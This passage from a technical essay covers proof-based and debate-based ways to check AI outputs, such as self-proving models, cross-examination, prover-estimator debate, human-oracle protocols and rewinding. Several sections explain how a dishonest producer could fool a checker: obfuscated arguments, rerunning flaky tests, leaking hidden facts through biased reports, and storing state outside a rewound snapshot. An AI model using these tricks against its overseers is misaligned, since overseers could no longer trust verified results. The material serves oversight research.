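The claim now contains only a hash of the artifact, a hash of the checking program and the word "pass". In earlier sections, the claim included the artifact itself, so the checker had to read all of it. The guarantee is also exact, because changing a single line changes the hash. The user's computer must still read the artifact once to hash it, but that is much faster than running a long test suite. A user who needs only one file from a large collection can verify that file alone if the producer used a hash tree.

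The producer needs to prove that it *knows* a passing file with this hash, not just that one exists. Different files can share a hash, so a proof of existence alone would be nearly useless. But if the producer knows a passing file that differs from the user's copy, it has found a collision, which the hash function is designed to prevent.

A proof is only as reliable as the check it passes. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug that no test covers, and a compiler will accept a program that does the wrong thing. A proof assistant's kernel verifies the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the user intended. If a bug makes the kernel accept an invalid step, the producer can prove that the kernel accepted it, but the step is still invalid.

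The zkVM can also have bugs. If its polynomial rules omit a condition for some instruction, a producer might prove a run that the real processor could not perform. Users must trust the zkVM's rules and the program that verifies its proofs, but one examination of both by experts can serve all users.

Tests that depend on timing or random numbers leave another gap. A defective program may sometimes pass such a test, so the producer can rerun the test until the program passes and prove only that run. For random numbers, the remedy is again to draw them publicly after the artifact is final.

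### Models that prove their own answers

Some answers are easy to verify no matter how someone found them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to give such an answer together with a proof of it. They call a model "self-proving" if, for most questions, it gives a correct answer and gets a fixed checking program to accept it.

Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof consists of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a valid proof is the pair −1 and 3, because

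−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, which is 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. Since 6 divides both numbers, it is the greatest common divisor. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because every integer combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

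The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

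Training on answers and proofs, which the paper calls transcript learning, requires a supply of valid proofs. For the paper's problem, a standard algorithm can generate them. For harder problems, one can sometimes start with a proof and construct a matching question, but the model may then learn the quirks of that construction instead of a general skill.

Reinforcement learning needs no example proofs, because the model produces its own and training reinforces only those that the checking program accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so the researchers started from a model trained on proofs. Reinforcement learning took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of the same idea.

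The model got the best results when its training examples also included some intermediate steps of the algorithm that computes the proof. It also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than those examples showed, so it was not just copying the steps.

Soundness depends on the checking program, not on this training. It holds against every possible producer, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the program works. A badly trained model fails to prove many of its correct answers, but it can't get a wrong one accepted. The best model here gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 2.6% of the pairs, and in those cases a user would have to ask again or find the answer some other way.

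If a model's average accuracy is 99.8%, a user still cannot tell whether a particular answer is among the 0.2% that are wrong. Checking a proof of each answer protects the user against such errors, but somebody has to write a checking program for each task and prove that it is sound. These methods also train a separate model for each task. The checking program reads the whole question and answer, so it saves work only when verifying an answer is easier than finding it.

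## Can a second AI system point the checker to the error?

The proofs in the previous sections expose errors even when nobody knows where the errors are, but producing such a proof takes a long encoding and a lot of computation. A rival system that has found the error can tell the checker where to look. In cross-examination, the producer writes out every step of a computation, the rival names one step as wrong, and the checker examines only that step.

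### Cross-examination

Suppose that a computation with s logic gates decides whether an artifact is correct. Each gate combines two bits into one, and the producer claims that the final output is 1, for "correct". The protocol described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues then works like this:

1. The producer writes down the value of every gate, including the output gate.
2. The rival names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If there is none, it names any gate.
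3. The checker reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs. Each input is either another gate's value or a bit of the artifact.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the gate's value is wrong for those inputs, or if the rival has named the output gate and its value is 0. Otherwise it accepts.

The checker makes log₂ s + 3 reads in total. For 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, that is 33.

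If the artifact is correct, the producer can write down the true values, and no accusation will succeed. If it is incorrect, the true output is 0, so a producer that writes 1 has at least one wrong value. The first gate with a wrong value, in the order the gates run, has correct inputs because they come earlier, so its value cannot follow from them. The rival names this gate, and the checker rejects the claim.

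The producer has to fix all the values before the rival responds, which it can do with a hash tree.

### How few reads are possible?

For some computations, the two sides can skip the full list of values and follow one path from the output gate back to the artifact, taking turns to point to the input that supports their side. The checker reads one bit for each level of gates and one bit of the artifact. A check that 2²⁰ lines are all clean can combine the lines in pairs over 20 levels, so the checker needs only 21 reads. But for a trillion gates arranged in a million levels, this method takes 1,000,001 reads, compared with 43 for cross-examination.

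If the correct verdict depends on every bit of an n-bit artifact, any method needs at least about log₂ n reads. The checker's first read is at a fixed position. Its second can be at one of two positions, depending on the first answer, its third at one of four, and so on. With ℓ reads, it can therefore visit at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates. If it could never visit some position, changing the bit there could change the correct verdict without changing which side wins. A million-bit artifact therefore requires at least 20 reads.

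Randomising the checker hardly reduces the number of reads it needs. For each position, take two artifacts that differ only there and require opposite verdicts. Suppose each side argues as it honestly would for the artifact that supports its case. The debate is then the same for both artifacts, so the checker has to read that position to tell them apart. A fixed procedure with fewer than log₂ n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 different positions across all its possible runs. It therefore gives both artifacts the same verdict in at least 7/8 of the pairs, and at least 7/16 of its verdicts are wrong. By Yao's principle, a randomised checker that errs at most a third of the time needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads, or 17 for a million bits.

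Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a debate can settle with a number of reads proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of n, even if it takes exponentially many steps. The suffix "/poly" means the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n.

One direction of the proof builds on a 2018 result by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate and showed that a polynomial-length debate can settle any problem in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. The debaters can then apply cross-examination to the judge's own computation. The producer writes it out, and the rival names a wrong step. In the other direction, a checker that makes c·log₂ n reads visits fewer than n^c positions, so a polynomial-size table can describe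 everything it does.

Nobody knows whether any problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 reads. A proof that some problem does would show that it requires at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound known for a problem in NP is about 5n gates.

### What takes the place of the encoding

Unlike a PCP, the list of gate values contains no useful redundancy, so random reads would almost certainly miss a single wrong gate. Cross-examination therefore depends entirely on the rival to find the error, and the checker accepts any false claim that the rival does not challenge.

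The producer must also write out the computation in steps that the checker can each verify from a few earlier values. A judgment that a whole contract is fair does not come in this form. The rival must also find the flaw and report it. A rival with enough computing power can recheck a billion gates, but two copies of the same AI model may overlook the same mistake in a less mechanical argument. Debate gives the rival a reason to object by rewarding each side for the other's loss, but this may not be enough if both systems aim to get the flawed artifact accepted.

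False accusations do little harm, because the checker examines the accused step itself.

### Two providers and a referee

Refereed delegation uses the same idea for buying computing power. A client gives the same program to several providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee decides who is right. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied this arrangement in a 2013 paper.

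The referee can find the disputed step by bisection. Suppose that two providers run a program for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, and summarise the contents of its memory at any point with a 32-byte hash:

1. The providers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.
2. The referee asks both for a hash of the state halfway through.
3. If the hashes match, the dispute is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half.
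4. After 40 rounds, the providers agree on the state before one step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out that step and rejects the result of the provider that got it wrong.

The referee reads 80 hashes, or 2,560 bytes, plus the few memory values that the step uses. Neither provider has to send the full list of steps, but the search takes 40 rounds of messages. Each provider runs the program only once. In the earlier example, a proof took 1,000 times as much work as the run, so two providers together would do about 1/500 as much work as the proof required.

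*Verde* (2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning, including neural network training. Its first phase finds the training step at which the providers' results first differ, and a second phase narrows the dispute further. This works only if honest providers get identical results, but different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest providers could disagree.

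Some of the rollups described earlier, called optimistic rollups, publish their results on Ethereum without a proof. Anyone can recompute a result and dispute it during a fixed window, usually about a week. The two sides bisect the computation until they reach a single step they disagree about, and a program on Ethereum carries out that step. Developers call a successful challenge a fraud proof, and the losing side typically forfeits a deposit. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final even if it is wrong. A short window might not give an honest challenger enough time to respond, especially if someone tries to block its messages, but a long one delays withdrawals.

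Someone also has to pay the watchers. If recomputing a result costs $1 and exposing a false one earns $10,000, a watcher profits only if more than one result in 10,000 is false. If the threat of exposure deters most cheating, watchers can therefore lose money, although a company with its own money in the rollup may watch anyway.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Many arguments are too long to write out. In recursive debate, the producer divides its claim into smaller claims, the rival disputes one of them, and the producer divides that one in turn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proposed change to a large program. The rival says that a function returns the wrong value, the producer traces the function step by step, and the rival disputes one call to a library. The judge then only has to check which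 version of the library is in use.

A dishonest producer can divide a claim so that the rival cannot tell which part is false. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and the producer claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both sides that x is not prime, but it does not reveal a divisor. The producer splits the numbers from 2 to √x (about 10³⁰⁰) into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but no known method can identify it in a realistic time. The rival has to guess a range, which the producer then splits into ten again. After about 300 rounds of guessing, the rival reaches the divisor with probability around 10^−300.

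This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by requiring the producer to write out the whole argument, so that the rival can check every step. A dishonest producer could not list 10³⁰⁰ divisions. But an honest producer must also write everything out, and for the change to the program that would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

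### Asking for probabilities

In prover–estimator debate, first published in 2025, the rival estimates how likely each of the producer's smaller claims is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. The producer picks one claim and says whether the rival's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim they have reached. The producer gains the size of the rival's error if it named the right direction and loses that amount otherwise.

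In the prime-number example, the rival can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while saying that at least one is false. Suppose the producer picked a claim at random and said 90% was too low, and the human judged that claim immediately. The producer would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, it would need to know something about where the divisor is. The rival can therefore reject the main claim without locating the flaw. In earlier rounds, the producer can also earn a reward by predicting the direction of an inconsistency between the rival's estimates for a claim and for its parts.

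A dishonest rival can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all ten smaller claims are true, the rival can still give each a 90% chance of being true and insist that exactly one is false. The producer can then show only that each estimate is off by ten percentage points, even though the rival is completely wrong about the main claim.

The protocol therefore requires the honest producer to have a stable argument. In an argument with stability ρ, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are coordinated. An argument whose conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true has ρ = 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes only that a majority do, then ρ is about 4 however many studies there are. The 2025 preprint's definition of stability caused an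 error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

An honest producer with a stable argument can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels, if it can answer every smaller claim. Some rival can keep a producer that often lies below this average, whether or not the argument is stable. Because the honest producer's guarantee requires stability, the protocol may reject a correct but unstable argument, such as a long mathematical proof in which every step matters.

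The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on some of them. The difference in rewards can also be small. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest producer is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096. The rival's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q smaller claims, which is about a billion for ten claims, so the producer has to divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

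### Sampling the smaller claims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the rival choose a smaller claim at random. Suppose the producer claims that a majority of 99 papers support some assumption, and marks 66 of them as supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are supportive, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are wrong. Even without knowing which marks are wrong, the rival can dispute one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one.

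If the producer had marked only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority. The rival can point this out, and the producer loses because its argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

For any rule that combines smaller claims into a conclusion, a linear programme finds the best probabilities for this random choice. The rival then picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so a debate with d levels exposes a false main claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024. Running 4,714 debates, each with one human judgment, exposes a false main claim at least 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, judging every claim at the bottom level would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

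This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, the rival's best strategy may depend on how the producer lies.

Li and colleagues also show that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box must ask the human judge at least on the order of ρ^d questions, including those the rival asks. For a claim that all of a million lines are clean, ρ^d is a million, so the linear rule from the first section applies again. A rival that can recognise a bad line without asking a human can help the checker avoid asking that many questions.

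### What else the checker learns

Even if the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the checker believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could argue truthfully that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests that neglected maintenance is the cause. The checker did not ask about the cause, and the verdict does not depend on it.

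The mathematical analysis uses a form of cross-examination in which the producer reports a probability for each random step. If a report is off by a small enough amount Δ, the rival cannot tell the error from ordinary sampling error. But a producer can shift every report in the same direction to signal a hidden fact. Over T steps, the information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the fact is known. Ignoring constants, a shift of 0.0004 would reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question after about six million steps.

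To remedy this, Holland and colleagues also let the rival challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel, but a steady shift does not, so the smallest detectable shift falls in proportion to 1/√W. A window of 10,000 steps makes it 100 times smaller, but the checker must examine all 10,000 steps to settle a challenge. The remedy limits this way of signalling, but other choices of evidence could still reveal hidden information.

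### How real judges respond

The theory assumes that the checker judges the final step correctly, but in experiments people usually have to weigh whole arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 human judges who had limited access to the evidence. Two copies of GPT-4o received reference sources and argued for opposite verdicts on a claim about COVID-19, and the judges could question them over three rounds. In 448 debates, the share of correct verdicts rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after. In 448 sessions with a single AI consultant, which argued for a randomly assigned side, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

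The consultant results show why a rival can help. By the paper's counts, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. But 30% of verdicts were still wrong after a debate. The sessions were also not fully independent, because each person took part in several.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters any hidden sources. Debate raised human accuracy on two-choice questions about science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

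The rival's ability may explain some of these differences. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges assess a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, which the judges could see in full. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment.

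## What if only a human can judge each step?

Unlike a debate, a PCP needs no rival to report the error, but its construction leaves no place for a human judge, who can answer the final question in a debate. The PCP for quadratic equations needs an equation for every gate of a computation. Suppose one gate answers the question "Is clause 12 of this contract fair to the buyer?" Its input is the text of the clause and its output is yes or no, but nobody can write an equation that connects them, so the producer can enter either answer and still pass every test. The proof shows only that the verdict follows from the answers the producer entered.

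A table with the right answer to every possible question would solve this in principle. For questions of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, it would have 2^1000 entries. One could also write out the equations of a neural network that predicts a person's answers, but the proof would then establish only the network's output, which may differ from the person's answer.

### Oracles and relativisation

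Chen and colleagues treat the human judge as an oracle, a fixed function that answers any question yes or no. The producer and the checker can both ask it questions, and the answer does not depend on who asks or what they asked before. An oracle can also represent a large database or the web.

A proof system relativises if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. The classical theorem that a single producer can prove any claim in PSPACE to an efficient checker does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem about debate does, which is one reason AI safety researchers turned to debate. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has argued that results on interactive proofs are relevant to AI safety only if they relativise. One reason, according to Guan and colleagues, is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

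No efficient proof system can relativise for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this for a random oracle in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*. A random oracle gives random answers, but always gives the same answer to the same query. Cryptographers use it as an idealised hash function in the "random oracle model" (ROM). The result covers short proofs about computations that query the oracle, even if the two parties exchange many messages and the producer has limited computing power.

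The reason is easiest to see when the output depends on every answer, as in a program that asks a million questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is even. A dishonest producer can make the output wrong by reversing the answer to one randomly chosen question and otherwise behaving exactly as an honest producer would. Every pattern of answers from a random oracle is equally likely, so a checker can't tell from what the producer sends which answer is false. A checker that asks 1,000 of the questions finds the false answer at most 0.1% of the time. Limiting the producer's computing power does not help, because cheating this way takes no more computation than being honest.

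The single-defect bound applies to answers as it does to lines. A PCP avoids that bound by changing the format of the proof, but people do not give their judgments in an error-correcting code. Chen and colleagues therefore study two special cases: computations that tolerate a few wrong answers, and oracles that already have a suitable algebraic format.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

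A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the producer writes down an answer to every question and uses an ordinary proof to show that these answers lead to the claimed output. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, since fewer errors could not have changed it. The checker then asks the human a random sample of the questions. With ε = 1%, 299 judgments expose a false output 95% of the time, whether the computation involves 10,000 questions or a billion.

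Property testing shows only that an artifact is close to correct. Here the checker learns that the list of answers is close to the true list, and robustness lets the checker draw an exact conclusion about the output from that.

The definition must be applied carefully when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a program's first question is whether a contract is with a consumer, and the answer determines whether the next 1,000 questions come from a consumer list or a business list. If the first answer is false, the remaining questions come from the wrong list, but the answers to them can all be true. Only one answer is wrong under the definition, yet the output may be completely different, so the program is not 1%-robust.

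Asking 21 judges the opening question and following the majority is enough to protect that step, if all of them agree on the true answer. Changing the majority then takes 11 false answers out of 1,021, which is just over 1%. The rest of the program must also tolerate up to ten wrong answers.

### Proving that the program asked the right questions

A producer could record a true answer to the wrong question. It might record "Does clause 12 mention the buyer?" with the answer yes, when the program would have asked "Is clause 12 fair to the buyer?" The human would confirm the answer, so the checker also needs evidence that the program would have asked the recorded question.

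If the artifact alone determines the questions, computing them takes no human judgment. An ordinary interactive proof can then show that the sampled questions are the right ones.

When questions depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues divide the computation into d levels, so that each question depends only on the artifact and on answers from lower levels. The checker works down from the top level to the bottom one, where questions depend only on the artifact. At each level, a proof of proximity shows that the sampled questions follow from the answers below. To check this proof, the checker reads a few of those answers and must then verify their questions in the same way.

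A proof of proximity shows only that *some* list close to the true one leads to the sampled questions, so the producer could use a different nearby list for each proof. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the producer send a checksum for each level before anything else. At most one list near the true one matches the checksum, so the producer has to use the same list throughout.

By the paper's formula, a level with a million questions of 100 bits each needs a checksum of about 80 million bits when ε is 1%, compared with about 101 million bits for the full list of questions and answers. At this size, the protocol saves a great deal of human judgment but little communication.

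Another version uses a hash tree and needs far less communication:

1. The producer runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. It proves, using Kilian's protocol, that it knows a list with this root for which the program asks exactly the recorded questions and reaches the claimed output.
3. The checker picks 2/ε random entries, and the producer opens them.
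4. The checker puts those questions to the human and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

With ε = 1%, the checker asks for 200 judgments and misses a false output at most 13.5% of the time, apart from the tiny chance that the producer breaks the cryptography. One root covers the whole list, so the checker doesn't need to go through the levels separately.

### An oracle that needs only one question

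If the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial, the computation need not be robust, and the checker asks the oracle only once. The producer constructs a polynomial G whose value at i is the program's i-th question, written as an element of a finite field, and a polynomial F that gives the answers, so that F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z. The producer commits to both polynomials and proves that the program reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers. The checker then picks a random point u, asks the producer for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether O(G(u)) equals F(u).

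Even one false answer makes F a different polynomial from O(G), and two different polynomials agree at few points. For a program with 2²⁰ (about a million) questions and an oracle of degree 2¹⁰, both polynomials have degree at most 2³⁰. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, they agree at a random point with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁸, so the checker almost certainly catches even a single false answer.

This works because a low-degree polynomial is itself an error-correcting code. But G(u) is a random field element, which does not correspond to any clause that a person could read and judge. A database is a more realistic case, because a standard method extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. Computing one value of that polynomial still requires adding up contributions from all the records, so someone the checker trusts has to do it. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards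 oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

The table compares the protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ℓ is the number of questions the program asks, n is the length of its input and D is the length of its longest chain of gates.

| Setting | Questions the checker asks | Checker's running time | What the producer must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions fixed by the artifact | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | – |
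| Robust, with d levels of questions | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | – |
| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | find hash collisions |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | solve a hard lattice problem |

In the first two rows, the checker's running time still grows in proportion to ℓ if ε is fixed. For a million questions and ε = 1%, εℓ is 10,000, which is then multiplied by D.

### Which judgments are robust?

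Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that changes with a few of their answers does not mean much. This is convincing for a verdict that sums up many opinions, but some meaningful requirements are not robust. For example, a single clause can break the requirement that "no clause lets the seller keep the deposit without delivering".

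A clear majority is hard to reverse by falsifying opinions. If 60% of a million opinions are favourable, a producer has to falsify a tenth of them to change the outcome, so judging 29 sampled opinions exposes a false claim 95% of the time. The checker could also sample opinions without a producer and see which side is ahead, which takes about 65 judgments for the same confidence. The producer's list saves more work when the majority is narrow. With 52% in favour, checking the list takes 149 judgments, while sampling alone takes about 1,700. As before, detecting errors takes fewer judgments than estimating a share.

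The condition "every clause must be sound" is not robust. If one clause in a contract of 1,000 is bad, the producer has to falsify only one answer in 1,000, and the checker must read most of the contract to have a good chance of finding it. If 5% of the clauses are bad, the producer has to falsify 5% of the answers, and 59 judgments have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The method therefore catches contracts with many bad clauses, as simple spot-checking already does.

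Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against careless mistakes. If each judge independently misjudges 10% of clauses, one judge reading 1,000 clauses will get about 100 wrong. If 21 judges read each clause and the majority decides, the chance that any of the 1,000 verdicts is wrong is about 0.14%.

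Asking 21 judges about each of the 1,000 clauses does little to expose a hidden defect. If every judge would recognise the one bad clause, the producer has to falsify 11 of the 21 answers about it, or about 0.05% of all 21,000 answers. Finding at least one of the 11 false answers with 95% probability takes about 5,000 judgments, five times as many as asking one person about every clause. In general, with k judges and n clauses, the producer has to falsify only a majority of the k answers about the bad clause, which for large k is just over 1/(2n) of all the answers.

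One could try to imitate a PCP by asking whether every clause in a random half of the contract is sound, but a person has to read 500 clauses to answer each such question, so two questions take as much reading as the whole contract. The questions do give the list of answers the redundancy it lacked, because a single bad clause makes the true answer no for about half of them.

### Where the answers come from

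In these protocols, the honest producer asks the oracle every question in the computation, and only the checker needs fewer judgments. If the oracle is a person who answers one question a minute without a break, a computation with 2²⁶ questions (about 67 million) would take about 128 years. In practice, an AI model would have to predict the person's answers.

The predictions would then have to be extremely accurate, because the checker rejects after a single mismatch. To pass a check of 299 questions 95% of the time, a model could get only about one prediction in 5,800 wrong. A few more errors would not change the output of a robust computation, but the checker would still reject it.

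A more tolerant rule can fix this if ε is well above the model's error rate. Suppose ε is 10% and the model mispredicts 1% of answers. If the checker samples 61 questions and allows up to two mismatches, it accepts a false output less than 5% of the time and rejects the honest model's correct output about 2% of the time. If the two rates are close, no sample of reasonable size can distinguish an honest producer from a dishonest one.

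Unlike an oracle, real judges also contradict themselves and each other. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore treats the person as a checker who can be wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues let the person's answers define what is correct. The deliberation paper cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking a contract into small questions may therefore produce answers that are easy to check but poor evidence about the contract.

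Somebody also has to write the program that presents the questions and combines the answers. For a contract, that program might be a lawyer's checklist, but there may be no agreed list of questions whose answers determine whether an essay is good. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

### Rewinding the producer

Guan and colleagues obtain a faster protocol by letting the checker rewind an AI model, which it could not do to a person or a company. The checker can save the model's complete state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then answers the second question with no memory of the first. They call a proof system that uses rewinding a rewindable interactive proof.

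Rewinding holds the producer to one fixed proof, as hash trees do in other proof systems. After the producer works out a long proof, the checker saves the producer's state and restores it before every read. Each answer can then depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the answers form one fixed table, as if the producer had written the whole proof down. If the producer makes random choices, the saved state must include the source of its randomness.

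Rewinding keeps the test as strong as it is with a written proof. For the PCP for quadratic equations, the checker needs 636 questions to reach a soundness error of 1%, compared with 8,593 under the earlier method of asking a second, isolated copy of the producer.

For a robust computation with human judgments, the protocol works like this:

1. The checker reads the program once and stores a summary that it can reuse for every artifact.
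2. The producer runs the program on the artifact. It encodes a record of the value of every gate, including the human answers, in an error-correcting code, but does not send it.
3. The two run an interactive oracle proof that the encoding is close to that of a valid record with the claimed output.
4. The checker picks about 1.8/ε questions at random. With the producer's help, it recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding.
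5. It puts those questions to the human and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

A valid record also contains the questions the program should have asked, given the recorded answers, because every bit of a question is either part of the artifact or the value of an earlier gate. The checker therefore does not need a separate proof for each level.

The total soundness error is at most 1/3. At most 1/12 comes from accepting an invalid record, 1/12 from recovering the wrong entries and 1/6 from sampling only true answers. With ε = 1%, one run takes 180 judgments, and repeating it independently reduces the error further.

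If the program has S gates, n bits of input and m bits of output, the producer's work is proportional to n + m + S, plus a smaller term for the sampled questions. After reading the program once, the checker runs in time about n + m + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Reading the program only once suits training, where developers might run the same list of questions on thousands of contracts. Like the first two protocols in the table, this one is sound against a producer with unlimited computing power, but the checker's running time no longer grows in proportion to the number of questions.

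### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small neural network that predicts the digit from only six bright pixels of an image. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The design came from a 2018 experiment on debate, in which the network was the judge.

The program queried the network on many random views of one image and output whether a majority of the guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶. The checker ran the protocol once for each image and number of views, with a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰.

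The checker used a median of about 76 questions, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. The largest program itself uses 840,000 times as many. The checker's running time rose from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds, while the time to run the program directly rose from 0.06 microseconds to about 16 milliseconds. Checking became faster than running the program at about seven million views, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size.

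This comparison understates the possible benefit. The researchers had computed the network's answers in advance, so each question was a table lookup that took about a quarter of a nanosecond. If a person or a large model had to produce every answer, checking would become faster than a direct run at a much smaller size. The producer took about 60 times as long as a direct run at the larger sizes, but much of that time went to arithmetic, which would matter less if each answer took much longer.

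The low number of questions depends on how robust these programs were. The experiment used the first 50 images whose 256-view programs had an ε of at least 1/8. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, so about 80% of the guesses were right on a typical selected image. An image with 59.4% of its guesses right would have an ε of about 0.094 and need 288 questions. At an ε of 0.01, the checker would need 2,828.

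Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that a checker could have decided these majorities from about as many random views without a producer. The protocol is needed for programs that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, but the experiment included none. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how its resource use grows, but not whether useful oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

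### What rewinding saves

To measure the effect of rewinding alone, the researchers used Flock, the system for proving large batches of hashes, a task that involves no human judgment or other oracle. They kept Flock's interactive oracle proof but replaced its hash trees with rewinding. Their producer was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. For the largest batch, about a million hashes, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

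Part of the gain comes from not building hash trees. A producer that builds a hash tree must also calculate every entry of the proof, but a rewindable producer can leave some of the work until the checker asks for a particular row. The rest comes from using a smaller field and a lower security level, which is enough when the checker sees every attempt.

These times exclude saving and restoring a large AI model, which Guan and colleagues treat as taking no time. The protocol restores the producer before every read, copying its state each time. For a model with a long conversation in memory, this copying could offset some of the time saved.

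### Memory outside the snapshot

Rewinding fails if the producer can store information somewhere that the checker does not restore. Suppose a model can write to a file on another machine. In the PCP for quadratic equations, the checker asks for the entry at a random position r, restores the model and asks for the entry at c + r. If the model has written r to the file, it can cheat in the same way as the adaptive producer described earlier and pass every run.

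A network connection, a shared cache or another running model could serve the same purpose. Even a clock breaks the theorem's assumption, because an answer could then depend on when the checker asks. The checker must therefore control everything the model can read from or write to during the proof. A developer testing its own model on an isolated machine may be able to do this, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet can do so only if the provider runs it on hardware the customer trusts to save and restore the model's state.
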